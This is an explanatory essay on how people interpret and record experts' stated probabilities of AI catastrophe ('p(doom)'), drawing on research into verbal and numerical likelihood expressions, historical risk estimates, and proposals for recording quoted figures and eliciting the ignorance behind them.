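Numbers also carry meanings beyond the amount. A likelihood word draws attention either to an event happening or to it not happening, which the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls the word's directionality. "There's a chance she'll win" and "it's uncertain that she'll win" may express the same probability, but people explain the first by citing her strengths and the second by citing her opponent's.

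Phrases that express about the same probability can lead people to give different advice. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment in which people read about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Other participants took both phrases to mean about 30 to 35 percent. Of those who saw only a numerical probability, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

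Percentages also direct attention toward an event happening or not happening, but more weakly than words do. Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because …". Even at 30 percent, people gave reasons for success as often as reasons for failure. When the outcome was undesirable, most of the reasons they gave were for it happening, even at lower percentages. "A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" therefore probably makes listeners think about how AI might do it, while "a 90 percent chance that it doesn't" would make them think about why it might not, though both state the same credence.

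Hubinger's ">10%" has a stronger direction because it gives only a lower bound. Teigen remarks that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout. Listeners also expect the true value to be fairly close to the bound, since someone who had a much larger number in mind would have said so. By that reasoning, Hubinger's readers would have understood something like 12 or 15 percent, though his words allow much more. CNN misquoted the figure as "under 10%", which turned the lower bound into an upper bound and reversed the direction.

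In ordinary speech, people sometimes use a bare number as a lower bound. Someone who says she has ten dollars for the taxi isn't denying that she has twelve. If people hear "10 percent" the same way, they will think a speaker whose real credence is 20 percent was being careful and one whose real credence is 3 percent was exaggerating. Applying this to doom figures is conjecture, and Teigen's experiments on bounds mostly concern quantities such as temperatures and prices.

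Listeners also have to decide whether the number describes the speaker's mind or the world. "I am 70 percent certain" describes the speaker, while "there is a 70 percent chance" sounds like a fact about the event. In a study by Teigen and Erik Løhre, people who said "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race said "it is 60% certain" about the same race.

People also support the two forms differently. Those explaining why they are a certain percentage *confident* mention what they know or remember, while those explaining why something is a certain percentage *likely* more often mention frequencies and other outside facts. This helps explain why critics who demand the data behind a p(doom) are angry. A speaker who says "a 10 percent chance" may mean only that she has thought about AI and feels this worried, but the phrase leads critics to expect something like accident statistics.

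The misunderstanding is hard to avoid in English when the probability is low. "I'm 90 percent sure that we'll survive" is normal, but hardly anyone would say "I'm 10 percent sure that AI will kill us all". A speaker with a low credence in catastrophe more or less has to say "there's a 10 percent chance", which sounds like a fact about the world. Hubinger's "I personally think it is >10%" avoids this by presenting the number as his own opinion.

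People also combine numbers and words differently. The psychologists Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found that when two financial analysts both call a profit "rather likely", listeners conclude that it is "quite likely". When both advisers give 60 percent, listeners tend to stay at 60. If someone hears Hinton, Musk and Amodei each give a figure between 10 and 25 percent and grows more alarmed each time, she may be treating the figures as phrases. (She could also have a good reason, if she started out thinking the risk was near zero and each expert moved her a little.)

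### Do digits make a claim seem better founded?

The usual worry is that a percentage makes a guess look like a calculation. As some evidence for this, Teigen cites experiments in which people trusted numerical estimates more than verbal ones, apparently because they took a number as a sign that an expert had measured something.

The effect isn't reliable. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found it again for low-probability forecasts that turned out to be inaccurate. When low-probability forecasts turned out to be accurate, words did better than numbers. With high-probability forecasts there was no difference. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance looks accurate as long as it hasn't happened, so these results suggest that using a number may make her somewhat less credible than using words would. But the participants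 knew how the forecasts had turned out, and nobody yet knows how forecasts of AI catastrophe will turn out.

Precision can make an estimate seem both more believable and more suspect. In an early study by Teigen, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that included it. Others, asked which estimate they would be more sceptical about, also picked the precise one. People tend to think precision is attainable in medicine but not in political forecasting, and these expectations also affect how they judge an estimate.

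Budescu and Wallsten recommend matching the precision of the language to the precision of the knowledge. Demis Hassabis's refusal to give a number was consistent with that advice. But although speakers prefer words, most listeners want numbers, and they sometimes get them. Kent writes that when analysts called something impossible to estimate, his agency's customers replied that nobody expected great accuracy, that the analysts were the experts, and that they would otherwise have to ask people who knew far less. The analysts then usually gave some estimate. An interviewer who asks for a p(doom) "just roughly" puts a guest in much the same position.

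### Kennedy's odds and Compton's

Two famous offhand odds of catastrophe are older than any discussion of p(doom), and people have often misreported what they referred to.

Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote in his 1965 biography of Kennedy that during the Cuban missile crisis, the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to Kennedy "somewhere between one out of three and even". Sorensen didn't specify nuclear war in that sentence, although people commonly quote the range as Kennedy's probability of one. Kennedy certainly feared that a war over Cuba would become nuclear.

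Kennedy also gave the odds afterwards, when he knew that the crisis had ended peacefully. Relief might have made him remember the danger as smaller than it had seemed at the time, or pride in having survived it might have made him remember it as larger. Sorensen gives no calculation behind the odds.

Kennedy's range is still more informative than "a serious risk of war" would be. It excludes 5 percent and stops at even odds, so he apparently didn't think war was more likely than peace. The odds double across his range, from 1:2 to 1:1. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is about equally wide, with odds from 1:9 to 1:4. If Sorensen reported him accurately, Kennedy gave a rough credence in a vaguely described event and expressed it in gambling terms.

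The physicist Arthur Compton's "three in a million" is a different kind of number, reportedly a limit on acceptable risk. Compton led part of the American atomic bomb project, and in 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's account of her interview with Compton, published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, he had decided not to go ahead if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the figure then came out slightly lower.

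Later writers often present three in a million as the scientists' estimate of the risk. In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the scientists' estimate was some unstated smaller number. Even Buck's account is doubtful. The physicists' 1946 report compares how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, which doesn't yield a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem from the start, later insisted that ignition was impossible. In his memoir, Compton sets a stricter condition than in Buck's interview, writing that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it couldn't ignite the air or the sea.

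Perhaps Compton or Buck used the number to mean "next to nothing". Kent lists "a million to one", along with "you're a shoo-in", among the conversational phrases that people use lightly and with great confidence. Although the phrase contains a number, people who say it don't mean to distinguish those odds from two million to one.

People can also use doom figures to express a limit. A researcher who says "more than 10 percent" may mean that the risk is higher than any sane society would accept, and choose 10 because it is clearly above that level. Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. To check for this meaning, an interviewer could ask what level of risk the speaker would accept. If she says one in a million, 10 percent isn't her limit and the figure must have another source. If she says 10 percent, the interviewer should ask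 how far above that she thinks the risk is.

### The case for "unlikely but serious"

English has no good word for a small chance of something terrible. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health research, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10 percent risk on average. Other vocabularies use very different words for a 10 percent chance.

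| Whose vocabulary | What it calls 10 percent |
|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Almost certainly not |
| Intelligence analysts in Wark's survey | Some slight chance |
| The American intelligence standard in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues | Very unlikely |
| Participants in health studies | Rare |
| A medical risk scale that Teigen describes | High risk |

The medical scale calls any risk above 1 percent high, but the doctors and students in another study thought "low risk" meant 5 to 10 percent.

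A researcher who thinks that AI will probably not kill everyone, but wants people to be very worried that it might, can't comfortably use any of these phrases. "AI will almost certainly not kill us" is correct at 10 percent on Kent's chart, but it would reassure people. Kent noticed the same problem at 30 percent, warning that if an analyst calls an important event "improbable", readers will probably think it much less likely than she does. "A 10 percent chance" avoids this because it conveys that the event is improbable while still drawing attention to the possibility that it will happen. The phrase would therefore be useful even to a speaker with no number in mind.

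The figure may also stand in for a word that interviewers don't accept. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose chances they couldn't estimate. That is close to what Axios calls shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But a guest who answers a request for her p(doom) with "it's possible" will seem to be dodging the question, so she may say "10 percent" where Kent would have written "possible". Hinton's "wild guess" would fit this use, as would the clustering of answers on a few round values.

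At least one person has described using a stated probability of AI catastrophe as a label. In the forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, the writer says they usually give 50 percent, although every future they can imagine ends badly if AI development continues. They use the 50 percent as a margin of error for everything they don't know or haven't considered, not to mean that things turn out well half the time.

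The writer's actual credence must then be at least 50 percent. Suppose there is an even chance that the writer's picture of AI is right, in which case doom is certain, and that if it is wrong, doom has probability *x*. The overall probability is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *x*

If *x* is 0.5, this comes to 75 percent, and it falls to 50 only if being wrong would guarantee safety. A listener who takes the stated figure as even odds will therefore overestimate the writer's optimism. A commenter suggested the term "Knightian uncertainty", which economists use for uncertainty that can't be expressed as a probability, and the writer agreed that the term fit exactly.

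### The case against

People who think the risk of AI catastrophe is serious give different percentages, including 5, 10, 25 and much higher values. If "10 percent" were simply the customary phrase for a serious risk, they should all use it. The percentages people give also fit what they say elsewhere. Yann LeCun, who regards the fear as far-fetched, gives less than 0.01 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, gives more than 95 percent.

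Words for risk come in grades, as percentages do, so choosing one percentage over another does not by itself show that a speaker is using numbers differently from words. Someone who says "a serious risk" rather than "a slight risk" has also placed the danger on a scale. If one speaker says 5 percent and another says 25, the difference could mean only that the second is more worried. Treating the second figure as five times the first assumes that the speakers care about ratios as well as order.

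Some spoken percentages are clearly used as numbers, in ways that such words can't be. Kent noticed that arithmetic doesn't work on likelihood phrases. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, but nobody adds "we believe" to lower the odds. Yoshua Bengio multiplies his probabilities, and Paul Christiano's probabilities for different outcomes add up as they should, which wouldn't be possible with a phrase like "a real risk".

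Amodei's 25 and 75 percent also add up to 100, but that is weaker evidence, since the loose phrase "fifty-fifty" does too. Hinton seems to care less about ratios, judging by his "Not really" when his figure went from one in ten to 10 to 20 percent.

Christiano has also expressed his fears without numbers, which makes them less precise. In September 2026, Axios quoted him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. In Wark's survey, the most common value for "could" was 50 percent, but only 60 percent of the analysts came within 10 points of it. Christiano's 2023 figures imply that he thought a takeover would kill most people about half the time. A reader of his 2026 post might take "could" to mean 5 percent or 80 percent, and would need the older figures to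 learn that he had once given a more definite estimate.

The answer differs between speakers. Bengio and Christiano use percentages as quantities, however rough. Hinton's range works more like a phrase such as "likely", though he has refused to widen it to cover everything from 0 to 100%. Hubinger and Amodei have said too little about their numbers to show how they use them.

### What else a forecast can do

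Harford lists several purposes that predictions serve besides informing people, of which the most common is small talk. Saying that Arsenal will win the Champions League, for example, starts a conversation and feels more intelligent than discussing the weather. People in Silicon Valley who exchange p(doom) figures at parties may be doing the same, and if so, the figures only have to be interesting.

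Forecasts also attract attention and build reputations. Harford thinks the AI companies have certainly attracted attention, at the expense of risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy without much success, but he heavily advertised the forecasts he got right. A doom forecaster can't advertise a success, so any reputation she gains must come from being known for the view now.

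People can even make predictions to save their own lives. Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about the court astrologer of Louis XI, who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Alarmed, the king decided to have him killed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer replied, "I will die just three days before Your Majesty," and saved himself.

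The astrologer chose his forecast entirely for its effect on the king. AI researchers who give a percentage in public may also have a reason to choose a number that listeners will act on, since many of them hope a warning will lead governments or companies to reduce the danger. If the number is too low, people will ignore it, and if it is too high, they may dismiss the speaker as a crank or give up hope. A figure between 10 and 25 percent would suit that purpose well, but a speaker might also give such a figure simply because they believed it.

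The last purpose Harford discusses is helping people decide, and he warns that an accurate number may not be enough for that. A maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its forecasts might have been accurate, but the company hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two governments that accept the same 10 percent might need opposite policies if one expects terrorists to misuse AI and the other expects AI to escape control. Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start the conversations that matter.

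### How to tell a phrase from a report

An interviewer can use a spinner with a balanced pointer to find out whether a speaker has a quantity in mind. Budescu and Wallsten (1995) call a person's uncertainty about an event precise if she can rank the event's likelihood against the chances of the pointer landing on sectors of different sizes. The interviewer could ask whether AI catastrophe is more or less likely than the pointer stopping on a red sector that covers a twentieth of the disc, then repeat the question with a fifth and a third. Because this method doesn't involve a bet, the speaker doesn't have to imagine collecting winnings after the world has ended.

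Suppose a speaker who gives a "10 percent" chance of AI catastrophe is asked to compare it with the chance of a spinner landing in a given sector of a wheel. If she says at once that catastrophe is more likely than landing in a sector covering a twentieth of the wheel and less likely than landing in one covering a fifth, and says the same a month later when the questions come in another order, her "10 percent" reports a credence, at least roughly. If she hesitates over every sector between a hundredth and a half, she may have a very imprecise credence. If she also finds the comparison beside the point, because she only meant that people should take the risk seriously, she was using "10 percent" as a phrase like "a real risk".

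Her reaction to the opposite wording would also help. If she is reporting a credence of 10 percent, she has to accept that there is "a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe", though she may dislike the cheerful emphasis. But if she said "10 percent" as a warning, she may reject the new wording because it sounds reassuring.

One could also study "10 percent" the way the researchers study "likely", by finding out what a particular speaker uses it to mean. She would give probabilities for many ordinary events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as product launches, court rulings and election results. If about one in ten of the events she rates at 10 percent occur, she uses the number in its usual sense, at least for ordinary events. If a third occur, either she is badly calibrated or she uses "10 percent" as a general term for "I wouldn't count on it".

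She might still use the number differently for extinction, as the avalanche forecasters seem to use "likely" differently for avalanches. The questions should therefore include both trivial and terrible events that experts consider about equally probable. If a speaker says 2 percent for a delayed flight and 10 percent for an equally improbable plane crash, the severity of the crash is raising her number, and severity is probably raising her figure for AI catastrophe too.

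## How should a quoted figure be recorded before anything is inferred from it?

An analyst estimating the value of AI safety might use a list of p(doom) figures that gives only "25%" for Dario Amodei. She assumes doom means extinction, multiplies 0.25 by a world population of about 8 billion, and gets 2 billion expected deaths. TechRadar made a similar assumption when it described his 25 percent as the chance of a "society-ending disaster".

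Amodei's own phrase was "really, really badly". He may have had in mind, say, a 5 percent chance of extinction, a 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 15 percent chance of futures that are terrible without mass death, such as a worldwide dictatorship. The expected number of deaths is then

0.05 × 8 billion + 0.05 × 0.8 billion = 440 million

which is less than a quarter of her first answer. The split is invented, but his words on stage don't exclude it. Rounding matters less here. Even if Amodei rounds to the nearest quarter, so that his 25 could mean anything from 12.5 to 37.5, her original answer only varies between 1 and 3 billion. She would have avoided the larger error if the list had kept his words next to his number.

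### Ten fields

A usable record of a quoted figure needs about ten fields, most of them only a few words long. The exact words should come from a recording or the speaker's own text, because even careful outlets paraphrase. In Axios's article on Amodei's appearance, Jim VandeHei asks Amodei for his "(p)doom number", but in an Axios post on X, reprinted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, VandeHei asks how likely it is that AI "ends in disaster". Many disasters would leave humanity alive, so the two versions of the question invite different answers.

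Each statement should have its own record, even when the same person seems to be repeating himself, because merging statements can hide differences between them. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quotes Paul Christiano as saying on a podcast that there was maybe a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead". The journalist added the words in brackets, and the headline kept only the top of the range. In his written breakdown, Christiano gave 22 percent for a takeover and 11 percent for one in which most people die. The spoken range includes 11 percent but not 22, so he may have been talking about the deadlier outcome, or he may have been speaking loosely.

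Merging different reports of a figure can produce a claim that the speaker didn't make on that occasion. Fortune reported that in April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10 to 20 percent, with no date. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* attaches the same range to human extinction within three decades, and Axios attaches it to extinction with no deadline. Someone who copies The Conversation's version into a record of the April interview changes the outcome from takeover to extinction and adds a three-decade deadline.

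If the speaker gave no date or condition, the record should show that none was given rather than include a plausible guess, which readers could mistake for something the speaker said. When a detail comes from another occasion, as Hinton's remark about other people's opinions does, the record should show that too.

| | Amodei, September 2025 | Hinton, April 2025 | Hubinger, September 2026 | Christiano, 2023 |
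|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | "Probability of an AI takeover: 22%" |
| Source | Axios summit, quoted by Axios | CBS interview, quoted by Fortune | His post on X, quoted by Axios | His own written breakdown |
| Question asked | His p(doom) | Not established | None (he was replying to Jacob Coxon) | Several, which he set himself |
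| Prepared or offhand | Spoken, but he had used the figure before | Spoken, but he had used the range before | Written the same evening | Written to clear up earlier confusion |
| Outcome | Undefined | AI takes control from people | All humans dead | AI takeover, with other outcomes listed separately |
| Horizon | None | None | Ten years | Almost all within ten years of powerful AI |
| Condition | None stated | None stated | None stated | People make realistic efforts to prevent it |
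| Own impression or pooled view | Not stated | Pooled, by his own account in 2024 | Own | "All-things-considered" |
| Form | Point | Range | Lower bound | Point for each outcome |
| Rounding interval | 22.5 to 27.5%, or 12.5 to 37.5% | 5 to 25% | The bound itself could be 5 to 15% | Very wide ("0.5 significant figures") |
| Comment on the number | "I really hate that term" | "Wild guess" | None | Best guesses that change from day to day |

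The source has its own row because a reader should be able to check the words, so the ten fields take up eleven rows.

When a reader asked whether Christiano's estimates allowed for efforts to prevent the danger, he confirmed that they did by calling them "all-things-considered." His answer doesn't show how much weight he gave to other people's opinions.

Evan Hubinger's "it" is also slightly ambiguous. His previous sentence said that AI "could kill all humans", so a very literal reader might think he meant a more than 10 percent chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone. Axios took him to mean the odds of extinction, which is the much more natural reading. His colleague Samuel Marks, replying to the same resignation, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but that broader outcome belongs only in the record of Marks's statement.

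### What the four records support

A quoted figure may be a credence the speaker already held, an estimate made up on the spot, a label for a wide range, a vague phrase put into digits, or a number relayed from someone else. A record can rule out some of these readings, and whatever is true under all the remaining ones is safe to repeat. This assumes that the speaker is sincere, which the record can't establish.

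Amodei had used 25 percent before September 2025, so he probably didn't make it up on stage. The other four readings remain open, though a later interview makes the wide range a little more likely. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), he complained that people quote his forecast about AI eliminating half of entry-level office jobs without its caveats. He said he had always told people he didn't know what would happen, and that the forecast was "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be".

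If his 25 percent is equally rough, and an order of magnitude means that the top of the range is ten times the bottom, the figure could stand for anything from about 8 to 79 percent. He was talking about jobs, though, and may be more exact about catastrophe. According to the summary published with the interview, he also reaffirmed a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational collapse". That is narrower than "really, really badly", since mass unemployment needn't bring down a civilisation. But the summary is a paraphrase from nine months later, so it can't establish which outcome he meant in 2025.

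The strongest claim that holds under every open reading is that Amodei does not regard the risk of a very bad outcome from AI as negligible. This holds even if, as Coxon charges, executives soften their language in public, because Amodei's private figure would then be higher. He probably also expects things to go well, since he gave that 75 percent, but this expectation would be uncertain if his figure for the bad outcome were a range reaching 79 percent.

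Hinton had been giving his range of 10 to 20 percent for ten months by the time of the CBS interview, so he didn't invent it on the spot. It may be his credence after taking other people's doubts into account, a rough label, or a way of passing on what his colleagues think. Under any of these readings, he considers an AI takeover a serious possibility but not a certainty. His remark that the probability is "very likely more than 1%" supports this without relying on the range. That remark also goes further than his "not inconceivable" of March 2023. But he had also told an audience that he actually put the existential risk above 50 percent, so it would be wrong to write that he thinks humanity will probably keep control, even though 10 to 20 percent seems to imply it.

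Hubinger's word "personally" makes it unlikely that he was relaying someone else's figure, but the other four readings remain possible. He might have had the number for years or settled on it while typing. The safe claim is that he thinks the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is too large to dismiss. This is more definite than the claim about Amodei, even though Hubinger's number is smaller, because it includes an outcome and a deadline. It leaves open how worried he is, since he set no upper limit. Axios also quotes him as writing that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, which explains his worry but doesn't set an upper limit either.

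Of the four, only Christiano's written breakdown rules out reading the figure as a stand-in for a vague phrase such as "a real risk", because nobody would split such a phrase into separate probabilities. He reached 22 percent by adding a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans take over to a 7 percent chance that a later generation, built by AI, does. He also wrote that he gave the numbers to quantify and communicate what he believed, so he wasn't simply relaying other people's. They may be credences he already held or estimates he formed while writing, and he described them as very rough. We can safely say that he considers a takeover a serious danger but not inevitable, and that he also takes seriously other ways AI could ruin the future. He added that only the 15 percent had much to do with his day job, and recommended that nobody defer even to that.

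The records don't justify ranking the four figures by size, from Amodei's down to Hubinger's, because no two records have the same outcome, horizon and condition. An earlier Axios column listed Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" beside Amodei's 10 to 25% and concluded that the makers of AI see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance" of catastrophe. That conclusion turns an upper limit and a range into one shared estimate.

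### How much the speaker doesn't know

Two speakers could have identical records and still differ greatly in how much evidence they think they have. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, therefore wants experts to state their ignorance separately.

Suppose an observer can see only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. An observer who gives a number for a star could be answering any of three questions.

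- How far does the evidence support a star? Only one face certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How likely is a star? If the hidden faces are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.
- How far does the evidence leave room for a star? Only the two blank faces are ruled out, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is 3/6, the share of the die she hasn't seen. Belief in this technical sense is not a credence, because she can have a credence of 1/3 in a star while her Belief in one is 1/6.

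Her Belief in a star and her Belief in a blank don't have to add up to 1, and Lohn explains why with characters from the board game Clue. Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives the jury 80 percent Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, they have learned nothing.

For AI, Lohn writes the three shares he asks experts for as [C, N, I], meaning certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is

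p = C / (C + N)

A stated 0.25 fits both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, Belief and Plausibility are both 25 percent. In the second, Belief is 0.1 percent and Plausibility is 99.7 percent, so the expert is giving a government a very different message, that the question of catastrophe is almost entirely unsettled. Lohn also considers an expert who has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and who says "probability" when she means Belief. Her 0.25 would be [0.25, 0, 0.75].

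Taken literally, Amodei's 25 and 75 percent give the first triplet, with zero ignorance, though he surely didn't mean to claim he had none. Hubinger's figure fits either kind of expert, because he didn't say what he thinks of the case for safety.

The answers to Lohn's two extra questions, "How strong is the evidence supporting this hypothetical outcome?" and its counterpart about the evidence against, could change how a reader combines experts. Take two who say 15 and 20 percent and have independent evidence. If they have no evidence against catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, their evidence adds up, and their combined Belief is

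1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

But if each is certain of everything except the roll of the dice, so that the first is 85 percent certain of safety and the second 80, one standard rule for combining them gives about 4 percent. Each has then supplied strong evidence for safety. The same pair of figures yields results that differ by a factor of almost eight, depending on what the experts meant by the part they didn't mention. (If both had read the same articles, their evidence wouldn't be independent, and Lohn recommends a kind of averaging that would keep the result between 15 and 20 percent.)

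The triplets could also show what a disagreement is about. The sceptical and concerned groups that Lohn discusses gave 0.1 and 25 percent respectively. He points out that both could have a Belief in catastrophe of only 0.05 percent, if the sceptics had a great deal of evidence for safety and the concerned group had hardly any. In that case, they would disagree only about the evidence for safety.

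### The Bayesian objection

Many people who use probabilities would reply that the number already reflects the speaker's ignorance. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* sets out the view that every p(doom) is a degree of belief and need only be consistent with the speaker's other degrees of belief. This assumes that the speaker has a degree of belief to report. If so, the objection to Lohn is serious, because a decision still needs a single probability.

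If a precaution costs 10 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing 100, a government that cares only about expected losses should pay when the probability of catastrophe is above 10 percent. The expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] clearly supports paying. The other expert's Belief of 0.1 percent is far below the threshold and her Plausibility of 99.7 percent is far above it, so the government gets no advice from her until somebody turns the two into a single figure.

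Acting directly on Belief doesn't work either. Someone who used her Beliefs about the die as betting rates would sell a $10 ticket on a star for $1.67 and one on a blank for $3.33. She would collect $5 and pay out $10 however the die landed.

Lohn's formula gives 25 percent for both experts, but it depends on the assumption that the unknown part of the question resembles the known part. A Bayesian who instead gave each hidden face of the die an even chance of having a star would put the probability of a star at 2.5/6, or about 42 percent, rather than 33. For the second expert, splitting her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety gives almost exactly 50 percent instead of 25. So even someone who wants only one number has to decide how to treat the ignorance.

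The distinction also matters if the government can wait. Suppose a study costs 1 unit and would reveal everything that can be known before the danger arrives. For the first expert, there is nothing left to learn, so the study is a waste. For the second, suppose the study would show for certain whether catastrophe is coming. The government could then buy the precaution only if needed, which lowers its expected cost from 10 units to 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 3.5 units. The government can't tell from "25 percent" alone which expert it is listening to.

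A Bayesian can accept all this without adopting Belief and Plausibility, because she can get much the same information by asking how far the expert's probability might move after a year of research. The objection therefore rules out replacing probabilities with triplets, but not asking the two extra questions, and Lohn wants to keep the probability anyway. He concedes that experts have had more practice with probabilities, and that the rules for combining triplets can give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical results. He also regards all these numbers as attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The two questions are probably more useful than the arithmetic, since an expert who answers "weak" to both explains her 25 percent better than she could by adding another decimal place.

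### Five questions for an interviewer

Much of the missing information is easy to get while the speaker is still there, since a willing guest could answer all of these questions in about two minutes.

| Question | One possible answer, and what it rules out | Another, and what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to happen for you to say it had come true? | "Everyone is dead" rules out a figure that includes job losses or dictatorship. | "I haven't decided" rules out a credence in one definite event. |
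| By when, and assuming what about regulation? | "By 2040, with the laws I expect" rules out a figure for all time or for a world that does nothing. | "Eventually, if nobody acts" rules out an overall forecast. |
| Did you have that number before I asked? | "Yes, for years" rules out an estimate made up on the spot. | "No" rules out a report of a figure already held. |
| What would you say if you ignored everyone else's opinion? | "The same" rules out a figure that she lowered or raised out of deference. | "More like 50" rules out treating the first figure as her independent impression. |
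| Would 2 percent have been wrong? Would 60? | "Yes, both" rules out a range that runs from 2 to 60. | "Not really" rules out a precise credence. |

A guest may answer carelessly or try to seem consistent, so even a clear answer rules something out only if she means it. "The same" is the least reliable answer, because someone who has heard colleagues' figures for years may no longer know what she would think without them. The last question could also influence her, so the interviewer should ask it only after she has given her own number, and offer one value well below that number and one well above.

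If there is time for only one question, it should usually be the first. If VandeHei had asked Amodei what "really, really badly" included, the analyst who used the figure of 8 billion people would have known whether she was counting deaths or something else.
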